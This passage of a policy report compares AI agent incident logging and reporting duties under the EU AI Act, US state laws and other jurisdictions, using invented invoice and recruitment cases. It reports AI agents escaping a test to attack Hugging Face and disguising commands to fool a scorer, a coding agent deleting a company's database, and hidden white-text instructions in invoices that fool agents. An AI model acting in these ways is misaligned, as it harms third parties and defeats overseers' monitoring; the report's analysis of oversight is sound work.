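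Who receives the report depends partly on corporate ownership. If the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the high-risk system, the report generally goes to the AI Office instead of a national regulator. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, introduced this rule with exceptions for critical infrastructure, safety-regulated products and a few other areas. If a company builds an agent on an unrelated company's model, the report would still go to the national regulator.

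Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* puts the maximum fine for failing to report at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Integrators and tool providers

A company that builds on somebody else's system can become its provider. Under Article 25, this happens if the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that creates an agent for sifting CVs. An employer that configures a general office agent to rank applicants could therefore take on all the provider's duties, even if it writes no software.

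The company that originally sold the agent then stops being the provider of that system. It must still help the new provider by handing over technical documents, explaining known limitations and allowing technical access for tests. But it has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Any seller of a general-purpose agent could put that prohibition in its terms. An employer that ignored it would have to log and report with no right under this rule to the seller's help.

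Tool providers have no logging or reporting duties of their own under these rules. Article 25(4) only requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus made breaches of Article 25(4) subject to fines. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, which would be an obvious place to require suppliers to keep logs and pass on request numbers.

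Suppliers that offer tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt. The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, so the paragraph still applies to the developer of an open-weight model.

The rule works best when the agent provider chooses the tools in advance. In the invoice case, the payment service may have no agreement with the agent provider. The rule is harder to apply when an agent picks a website or another company's agent in the middle of a task, because nobody could have signed an agreement beforehand. It is also unclear whether a service that an agent merely visits counts as "used" in the system under Article 25(4).

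### Developers of the most capable models

Article 55(1)(c) applies to developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which are roughly the most capable ones. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty, which requires developers to track and document serious incidents and to report relevant information and possible corrective measures without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national regulators. The Commission has published a reporting template and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should ease a little the worry that a company's lawyers will advise it to stay silent.

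Unlike the duty in Article 73, this one does not depend on what a customer uses the model for, so a developer might have to report an incident involving an invoice agent even though the agent provider does not. The Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, not for models, so the Commission relies on its own guidelines and on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply.

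Commitment 9 of the Code's safety and security chapter covers incident reports. In the version published in July 2025, signatories have between two and 15 days to send a first report, depending on the harm. The Code sets a five-day limit for first reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's list of harms does not mention.

### When the duties start

The Digital Omnibus became law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems days before they were due to apply. Lawmakers said this was because the technical standards and the national regulators were not ready. Forkast reports that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities by June.

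| Duty | Articles | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents | 55(1)(c) | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Logging, log retention, deployers' notices and supplier agreements, for Annex III uses | 12, 19, 25 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties, for systems in safety-regulated products | 12, 19, 25 and 26 | 2 August 2028 |
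| Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents | 73 | Formally 2 August 2026, but probably no effect before December 2027 |

The Omnibus also seems to have delayed Article 73 in practice, although it did not formally postpone it. The European Parliament and Council postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk, Article 6, is in Section 1 and was therefore postponed. Until Article 6 applies, it is hard to see who would have to report. The law firm Pinsent Masons, describing the lawmakers' provisional deal, listed incident reporting among the requirements for high-risk systems that they planned to delay.

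If a provider puts at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new rules start, the Act will apply to that type of system only after its design changes significantly. A recruitment agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid the logging and reporting duties for years. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. Companies often replace the model inside an agent, so the duties may apply sooner if regulators treat a new model as a significant design change.

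The Article 73 guidelines are not final either. The Act required the Commission to issue them by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) presented a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November. The guidelines were still in draft at the end of May 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Several lists in the draft end in a placeholder for more examples. Spain's AI regulator has issued its own guide to reporting serious incidents, which Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* describes.

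### The invoice agent and a recruitment agent

The invoice agent is not high-risk, so Articles 12, 19, 26 and 73 would not apply to the misdirected payment even after December 2027. The agent provider could delete its logs the day after the payment without breaking the Act's retention rules.

The payment might not be a serious incident even if the agent were high-risk. The draft guidance treats harm to property as serious if the owner can no longer use the property as intended, and suggests that the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. This test may work for a machine, but it is unclear how it would apply to 48,000 euros in a bank account.

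If the model has systemic risk, its developer must report serious incidents to the AI Office. One misdirected payment would probably not qualify, and the developer would be unlikely to hear of it. Thousands of similar payments across many customers might qualify.

Other EU laws could apply and fill some of the gap around tool providers. As a financial company, the payment service may have to report major technology incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. The manufacturer may be subject to the NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law that requires companies in important sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Data protection law requires companies to give notice of some leaks of personal data. But the first two laws deal with major disruptions, and this payment used a valid credential and disrupted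 nothing. Most likely, no company would have to tell a technology regulator that an AI agent had sent the money to the wrong account.

The outcome is very different for a recruitment agent. In an invented example, a retailer buys one that goes on sale in January 2028. It reads applications, rejects some applicants by email and books interviews for the others through an outside calendar service. In August, a manager notices that the agent has rejected almost every applicant from one ethnic group.

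Employment is one of the Annex III areas, so the agent is high-risk. The draft guidance uses almost the same situation to illustrate a reportable breach of fundamental rights. It also gives an example of indirect harm, in which a recruitment system discards qualified candidates and the employer considers only those who remain.

The retailer must tell the agent provider within 24 hours, and then tell the regulator. The provider has 15 days to report, or two days if the same practice has harmed people's shared interests in enough other member states. The regulator must inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, which can then ask it for documents.

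| Party | Invoice agent | Recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | No duty to log or report under the high-risk rules | Builds in logging, keeps the logs it controls, reports the incident and investigates |
| Deployer | No duty to log or report under the high-risk rules | Keeps the logs it controls, monitors the agent, tells the provider and then the regulator |
| Tool provider | None | Written agreement with the agent provider, unless the tool is free and open-source |
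| Model developer | Reports serious incidents to the AI Office if the model has systemic risk | The same, plus a written agreement with the agent provider |

In the recruitment case, both companies could have deleted the January logs by August, because the minimum retention period is only six months. The provider of a recruitment system should arguably keep logs for longer, since discrimination usually shows up as a pattern across many decisions. The draft guidance also limits reports to breaches that interfere significantly with fundamental rights on a large scale. If the agent had rejected only one applicant because of her ethnicity, the provider might not have to report it, even though the harm to her would be the same.

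### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

OpenAI reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office, but lawyers and commentators disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026) doubts in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act required the report. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) used the case in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* to argue for better rules on sharing information.

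The Act's text allows both readings. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The attack happened during an internal test, and an unreleased research model carried out most of it. However, Arnold and Llerena name GPT-5.6 Sol as the other model involved and describe only the research model as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, the exclusion would not cover it. An incident that involved only unreleased models would be much easier to place outside the Act.

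The exclusion also does not cover testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI meant its test to stay in a closed environment, but the agents reached another company's live systems. It seems odd for the test to remain exempt because it reached those systems through a failure of its safeguards, though the drafters were probably thinking of planned trials.

It is also uncertain whether the harm was of a kind that must be reported. The agents took data and private code, but nobody died and there was no irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. Any duty to report would have to arise from harm to property, a breach of rules such as those on data protection, or the Code's broader category of cybersecurity breaches. The Code supports the view that developers should report such an attack, but it is voluntary, so it cannot determine what the Act requires.

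The Commission's public statements have not resolved this. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that senior officials told Reuters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public. Anthropic's account does not mention informing the Commission. One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally, and the AI Office later opened the investigation that Fischer and Presta describe.

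The same problem came up again in September, when a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presented this as a failure to follow EU rules, but acknowledged that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Without a published interpretation from the Commission, outsiders can't tell whether a company that reports one incident and not the next is being inconsistent or is applying an unclear threshold in good faith.

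The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over model developers on 2 August, after the Hugging Face attack. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

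One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set, about training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies. Developers risk fines if their answers are incorrect or misleading.

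A developer can report only what it notices, so the questions about monitoring may turn out to be more useful than an argument over one report. Customers can also provide information about incidents. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a complaints channel for companies that build on another company's model. They can use it if they suspect the model's developer of breaking the rules, including the duty to report serious incidents. An agent provider that knew of an unreported incident could complain this way, although it might hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on.

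### How well the Act fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents undermine three assumptions behind the Act: that a system's boundaries are clear when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a clearly separate role. They illustrate the problem with an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to employees who asked, and offered to deliver products in person. The losses were trivial, but they came from many decisions over a month rather than from any single output.

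They also argue that agents widen existing knowledge gaps between model developers, agent providers and deployers. The Act relies heavily on providers to disclose information to the next company in the chain, but this disclosure does not solve the problem of many hands if each provider knows only its own part. The division of work between the AI Office and national regulators could slow intervention further.

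Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* makes the narrower criticism that the Article 73 draft assumes one agent, one event and a simple link between cause and harm. It argues that some of the most serious risks come from several systems whose effects build up.

Suppose, for example, that an employer uses three agents from different companies, one after another, to find candidates, screen their CVs and choose whom to interview. Each agent lets through 80% of the men it considers and 60% of the women. After the first agent, a woman's chance of remaining is 75% of a man's. After all three, about 51% of the men remain and 22% of the women, so her chance is 42% of his. Each provider sees the smaller gap in its own logs and might decide that it does not need to report. Only the employer can see the full effect, and to do so it must compare the first list of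 candidates with the last.

The criticism is fair, but the draft does not rule out such cases. It treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have happened in the same form without it, and it includes indirect effects. Each of the three agents could meet that test, so each of the three providers might have to file a report. The draft lacks a way to combine these reports and a rule for deciding which company should look at the whole process. The Commission could add both to the final guidelines without changing the Act.

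Some of the Act's other features suit agents better than its critics suggest. A provider needs to establish only a reasonable likelihood, not proof, of what caused the harm before it reports, and its first report can be incomplete. This helps when the evidence is spread across several companies. Both the deployer and the provider must contact the regulator, so the regulator can still learn of an incident if one of them fails to report it. The contracts required by Article 25(4) could also give an agent provider access to records that a tool provider would otherwise have no reason to share.

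The larger problem is that most agents are not high-risk. Better guidelines on Article 73 would not help with the invoice agent or a coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database. For these agents, the Act relies on the duties of model developers, who are often furthest from the harm. Even so, few governments had gone as far as the EU. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI.

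## Who must report in the United States and other countries

Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law in the United States clearly requires an AI company to report that one of its agents has broken into someone else's system. The closest rules are three state laws, which cover only the developers of the largest models and only extreme events. Outside the US, China and the EU, a recent survey of national rules found no binding duty on the company that built the model.

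### Three state laws

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The company must itself use that much computing power, so an agent provider that fine-tunes another company's model would probably not count.

A frontier developer must report a *critical safety incident* involving one of its models. There are four kinds:

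- someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- loss of control of the model causes death or injury
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

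A *catastrophic risk* is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than a billion dollars in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report can be short, and the developer can amend it later. On the state's form, the developer gives the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model.

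Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a reporting portal that is open to the public as well as developers, so a company like Hugging Face could use it after an attack. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) largely follows California's wording and replaced the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Frontier developers have 72 hours to report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger, as in California (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, the attorney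 general enforces the Act and private parties cannot sue under it.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law. It gives frontier developers 72 hours to report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, and it has the same 24-hour rule as California's law.

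The deadlines in the two newer laws also start running earlier. California gives a developer 15 days from when it discovers an incident, while Illinois gives it 72 hours from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York's legislators won a similar change after Hochul had proposed California's deadline. The starting point may matter as much as the number of days, because a company can spend weeks confirming what happened. If the Medicare breach had been reportable in Illinois, the deadline would probably have passed early in the weeks OpenAI spent validating the facts.

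### Who and what the state laws leave out

In the invoice case, the model developer might be a frontier developer, but the agent provider, the manufacturer and the payment service would have no duties under any of the three laws. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others, so a company that only uses an agent does not deploy a model in this sense.

When a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, these laws might have covered only one of the companies involved, Anthropic, which had trained the model. Anthropic would still have had nothing to report, because nobody was hurt and the loss was far below a billion dollars. The California and Illinois laws also don't require anyone to log an agent's actions.

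The reporting threshold is high even for frontier developers. Fischer and Presta conclude that no incident so far in which an AI agent broke out of its test environment has clearly met it. The attack on Hugging Face was a cyberattack without human supervision, but it injured nobody, and only the last of the four kinds of incident requires no harm. OpenAI's agents did disguise some of their commands, but they did so to fool an automatic scorer. It is debatable whether this subverted the developer's monitoring or showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

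The penalties are modest for companies of this size. California allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to a Reuters explainer that CNA published in September 2026. The version of SB 315 that passed the first chamber of the Illinois General Assembly set a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois penalties applied only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller frontier developers had to report but faced no fine if they didn't.

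Other companies may also learn little from the reports. California and Illinois exempt the reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries once a year. California's summaries are due from January 2027 and Illinois's by January 2029. The agencies can pass individual reports to other parts of government, but a company whose systems share a reported weakness might have to wait for the summary.

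### What general law reaches

Other US laws fill part of the gap, and some apply to companies that the state AI laws leave out. CNA's explainer describes three kinds:

- Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they determine that it is material to investors.
- All 50 states require companies to notify individuals, and sometimes regulators, of breaches that expose certain personal information.
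- Federal laws add similar duties for some companies in industries such as health care and finance.

These duties generally fall on the company that suffers the breach, so a hospital that uses an agent, or a bank whose systems an agent accesses, might have to report an event even if the model developer does not.

However, lawmakers wrote these rules for other problems. The misdirected payment exposed no personal data and would not be material to most investors. PocketOS's agent deleted customers' data, but a law about exposed data might not cover deletion.

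According to the explainer, a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if there is no data breach, effect on investors, harm to consumers or relevant industry rule. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that conceals known dangers or exaggerates its safeguards, but that power covers misleading conduct and does not create a general duty to report.

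### Bills in Congress

Several bills would create a federal reporting duty, but none had become law by the end of November 2026. One of them, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require certain model developers to send reports to the Secretary of Commerce. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, the Commerce Department would decide which models to cover, and their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. The department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents.

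Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* on 25 June. In July, LegiScan (2026) listed it as referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, with no amendments. The bill would make a model's attempt to evade human oversight reportable, according to another PYMNTS article, so it could cover much more of what happened in 2026 than the state laws do.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), another bill in the U.S. Congress, would establish federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Representative Jay Obernolte sponsors the bill, and its text dates from 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that developers would have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in an earlier proposal. The bill lists four triggers for a report, three of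 which apply even if no harm has occurred. It would also create a public register of large frontier developers.

Under a third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, leading AI companies would have to report incidents, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

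All three bills focus on developers, so an agent provider that buys access to a model would probably still have no duty to report. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a broader but voluntary scheme. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would collect reports of AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws in a national database. This scheme seems better suited to an event like the PocketOS deletion, although the companies involved could choose not to report it.

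A federal law could also simplify developers' duties under state law. California may let a developer comply with its reporting rules by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. Illinois has a similar arrangement, but the federal rule would also have to require independent audits.

### What twenty other jurisdictions require

The US debate is mostly about the companies that build frontier models, and few other countries have such companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules in 20 places that host no frontier developer, including the EU, the UK, India, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. It excludes the US and China.

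Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, legal databases and regulators' websites. They found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that address general-purpose AI or its particular risks, and recorded who has to do what under each one. They recorded that a jurisdiction had no rule on a subject only after completing a fixed search and having an outside expert check the results for that jurisdiction.

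Eight of the 20 jurisdictions in the sample impose no duty to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have only the duties in EU law, so half the sample has no reporting duty of its own.

Schwab and colleagues looked for four elements that make a reporting duty enforceable: an authority to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. They found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting. Only six set a specific deadline, and 19 set no consequence for a company that fails to report. Three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two of these are European, and the third covers generative AI in Brazil's courts, which must report adverse events to another state body within 72 hours.

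Nine of the 27 provisions address the provider. Only three of those are binding and in force, and all three are in EU law. Of the other six, four are European, UK and Australian guidance, and two are in a Brazilian bill that has been before the legislature for more than three years.

Outside the EU, the only private companies with a binding duty to report are online intermediaries in India. They must report material involving an offence if another law makes that offence reportable. An intermediary that fails to act can lose its legal protection for what users post, but the rule sets no deadline for the report.

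The study counts only rules aimed at general-purpose AI, so a country with no reporting duty in the dataset may still have ordinary cybersecurity or data-breach laws that cover an agent's actions. It also counts only duties triggered by harm, so it can leave out rules on near misses. Schwab and colleagues based their categories partly on the EU AI Act, and they acknowledge that this partly explains why the EU covers those categories best. Even so, all five European provisions they count apply to providers, although the Act also requires deployers of high-risk systems to notify providers and regulators. The study is therefore stronger evidence about providers' duties than about deployers' duties.

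Every reporting duty requires one actor to report on what it controls. A provider reports on its model, a deployer on its own use and an intermediary on its service. No rule requires anyone to combine the reports or compare them across models, and no public body is responsible for doing so.

Suppose the same doctored invoice fooled agents from three providers at 40 manufacturers. Even if every company were required to report and did, each report would describe only that company's part of the problem. An official might notice the connection, but nobody would be required to look for it.

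### Singapore, South Korea and China

Singapore's framework for agentic AI includes logging, but it is voluntary and creates no legal duty to keep logs. The country's 2024 framework for generative AI mentions incident reporting, which Schwab and colleagues count among plans for a reporting system that does not yet operate.

Such guidance can still help companies divide up the work. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing agents' risks, and concludes that no single organisation can ensure that agents are reliable and secure. A manufacturer could use guidance like this to decide which logs to demand in a contract with an agent provider, even though no law requires them.

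South Korea's binding AI law covers developers and other AI businesses but does not create a way to report serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues describe the reporting rule, which is in guidelines for the financial sector. A financial company should tell its supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could grow into a risk to the financial system has occurred or may occur. The company reports through the system that banks and similar companies already use for other incidents.

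The guidelines are voluntary, with no fixed deadline and no penalty for failing to report. Schwab and colleagues argue that guidance from a financial supervisor still has practical force, because the supervisor already oversees the company and can raise the matter at their next meeting. The guidelines also cover events that have not yet caused harm. Unlike the EU's voluntary code, they do not require the company to first judge how serious such events are for an AI model's overall safety.

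Unlike most of the rules above, Korea's could apply to a tool provider. If the payment service in the invoice case were a Korean financial company, it would be the party expected to report, although one payment of 48,000 euros would not threaten the financial system. In summer 2026, the Korean government was consulting on a draft notice that may add reporting duties under the main AI law for operators of the most powerful models.

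China's Cybersecurity Law requires *network operators* to keep network logs for at least six months, whether or not AI is involved. Network operators include the owners and managers of networks and companies that provide services over them. If the invoice case happened in China, the law would cover the model developer, the agent provider and the payment service, and probably the manufacturer too.

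This rule applies much more widely than the EU's logging rules for high-risk AI, but the logs may contain less useful information. A network log can show that the agent provider's server contacted the payment service at 09:14 but leave out the prompt, the model's reasoning and the clerk's approval. The rule is also about keeping logs, so a regulator would not automatically learn of a misdirected payment.

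The table below compares the main duties, with one line for the EU.

| Jurisdiction | Party | Trigger | Deadline | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Yes |
| New York | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident, or reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | From 1 January 2027 |
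| Illinois | Frontier developers | Reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | From 1 January 2027 |
| US securities rules | Public companies | Cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | 4 business days | Yes |
| European Union | Providers of high-risk systems; developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days for high-risk systems; "without undue delay" for models | Yes, but the high-risk duty probably has no effect before December 2027 |
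| India | Online intermediaries | Material involving an offence that another law makes reportable | None stated | Yes |
| Brazil | Courts | Adverse event involving generative AI | 72 hours | Yes |
| South Korea | Financial companies | AI incident that has or may have occurred and could threaten the financial system | "Immediately" | No |
| Singapore | No company has a reporting duty under the AI frameworks | None | None | No |
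| China (logging only) | Network operators | None; logging is continuous | Keep logs for at least six months | Yes |

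## The case for placing the duty on each party

Most of the reporting duties described so far fall on companies that build AI, whether they train large models or sell high-risk systems. Lawmakers and regulators could choose other parties, as South Korea did when its financial guidelines addressed banks and similar companies. Any of the four main parties in the invoice case could log the payment or report it, but the best party for one job may be a poor choice for the other.

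### Five tests

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) is a voluntary guide from UC Berkeley. It proposes that a company in the chain should take on a risk-management task if it has enough information and capability to do something useful, or substantially more than the others have. The principle also covers a company that could develop the capability, so a company cannot escape a duty by choosing not to monitor its own product.

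Reed and colleagues use similar criteria: contribution, knowledge, control and the capacity to prevent harm. They warn that putting the whole burden on one company would make it liable for things it neither knows about nor controls.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Steven Shavell's 1987 economic analysis of accident law, in which liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several companies can each reduce it, exempting one of them gives that company too little reason to invest in prevention.

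These principles concern responsibility for AI in general. For the narrower duties to log and report, they suggest five tests:

- **Knowledge:** does the company learn of the action, and does it learn of the harm?
- **Control:** could it have changed whatever caused the harm?
- **Cost:** what would it have to spend on recording, storage and privacy protection?
- **Incentive:** what does it lose by speaking up?
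- **Reach:** can a regulator find the company and make it comply?

The tests can conflict. The company that controlled the cause can explain and fix the fault, so its report may be the most useful, but that company is also the most likely to be blamed. Reed and colleagues argue that a company that monitors thoroughly creates evidence against itself and is obliged to intervene, while one that monitors minimally can plead ignorance.

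Suppose that reporting the misdirected payment would cost the agent provider 100,000 euros in claims and lost customers. If it stays silent and the regulator finds out, it pays the same 100,000 plus a fine of 200,000. If the probability of discovery is *p*, silence costs 300,000 × *p* euros on average, so it is cheaper than reporting whenever *p* is below one third. The regulator could raise the fine, or it could raise *p* by making sure that another company has an independent record of the payment, which is a reason not to rely on one company for both the log and the report.

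The table applies the tests to the invoice case. Its entries on cost are the least certain because, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, nobody has yet studied in depth how the value of detailed logs compares with their storage costs and privacy risks.

| Test | Model developer | Agent provider | Deployer (manufacturer) | Tool provider (payment service) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Has the text, but rarely learns of the harm | Has the agent's steps, but needs a customer to say that one was wrong | Learns of the harm when the supplier complains | Has the transfer, but may not know that an agent requested it |
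| Control | Training of the model | Software, instructions and choice of tools | Permissions and human approvals | Checks before the money moves |
| Cost | Low per request, but with a large privacy risk across all customers | Low, because one design serves every customer | High if it has to build its own system | Low, because it already records payments |
| Incentive to stay silent | Reputation | Reputation and customers' claims | Blame for how it set up the agent | Weaker, unless its own checks failed |
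| Reach | Few companies, often abroad | Many companies, some abroad | Usually local, but very numerous | Good for supervised financial companies, poor for many websites |

### Model developers

Developers can see patterns that their customers can't. Suppose the same sentence in white text appears in invoices sent to 40 manufacturers, whose agents come from three providers but run on one model. Only the model developer receives all 40 prompts. It could also change the model so that similar sentences no longer work.

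*Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, summarises public comments on who should be accountable for AI. Some commenters favoured developers because they make critical early decisions and know things that others don't. Developers are also easier to supervise, because there are perhaps a few dozen large ones, while a regulator could not monitor every company that uses an agent. The EU's AI Office, for example, had about 125 staff in late 2025, according to Gardhouse and colleagues.

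However, a model developer usually doesn't see the effects of an action. All 40 prompts lead to payment requests that look ordinary, and the suppliers complain to the manufacturers. To find the bad payments on its own, the developer would have to search its customers' business documents for possible problems without knowing what each customer owed to whom. Many customers have paid for contracts that prevent such searches.

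The developer doesn't have to find every case itself. Barrett and colleagues propose that companies further down the chain tell it about critical incidents and near misses that could seriously affect others. Once the developer receives one manufacturer's complaint, it can search whatever records it still has for the same sentence. It therefore seems reasonable to require the developer to report patterns, based on such notices and its own safety alerts, but not every harmful action, since that would mostly penalise it for what it could not know.

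The case for making developers log everything is weaker, since the agent provider has most of the same text. But often only the developer can record the model's full reasoning and the exact model version. When a developer tests its own agents, as in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026, it is the obvious party to log and report.

### Agent providers

The agent provider has the best claim to be the main logger because no other company can record so many of the steps so cheaply. Its software assembles each prompt, receives each reply and sends each request to a tool. If it adds a log field for the clerk's approval or the payment service's transaction number, every customer gets the improvement.

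Chan made an early version of this argument in 2024. *Visibility into AI Agents* uses "deployer" for the company that runs an AI system and serves it to users, which is usually the agent provider in this report's terms. A deployer can see inputs and outputs by default, so it can attach identifiers to an agent's requests, monitor them as they happen and keep logs. The paper presents these measures as options that need more research and doesn't call for immediate adoption.

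*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that act for account holders on other companies' platforms, proposes holding agent providers responsible if they fail to keep required logs or if an agent acts outside its permissions. Providers of high-risk agents might also have to buy insurance or post a bond. The paper's model suggests giving responsibility to whoever can best prevent, monitor or control a risk, though it does not prove that the proposed allocation is the only sensible one.

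Placing the duty on the provider is difficult because the provider may never see anyone use its agent. A customer might run the software on its own servers or insist that the provider store nothing. Requiring the provider to collect the logs anyway would undo an arrangement that protects the customer's data.

A regulator could separate the duty to build logging into an agent from the duty to keep the logs. The provider would have to supply an agent that records its consequential actions by default, in a form that other companies can read. Whoever runs the agent would have to store the records. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems divide the duties in a similar way, but there is no technical reason to limit this division to high-risk systems.

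A second difficulty is that the agent provider has a reason to omit or alter entries in its log, since the log may be the best evidence against it. Registering records with an outside organisation and comparing them with the payment service's log would make this harder, though some omissions could still go unnoticed.

The agent provider depends on its customers to tell it about harm. When a customer complains, the provider can check whether other customers' agents read the same invoice, identify the missing filter and add it. The manufacturer can do none of these things. The provider is therefore the natural party to report a fault in its product, though it probably won't be the first to know that money has gone missing.

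### Deployers

The manufacturer is the first of the four parties to learn that the payment was wrong. It can also describe the harm, while the other companies would have to infer it from technical records.

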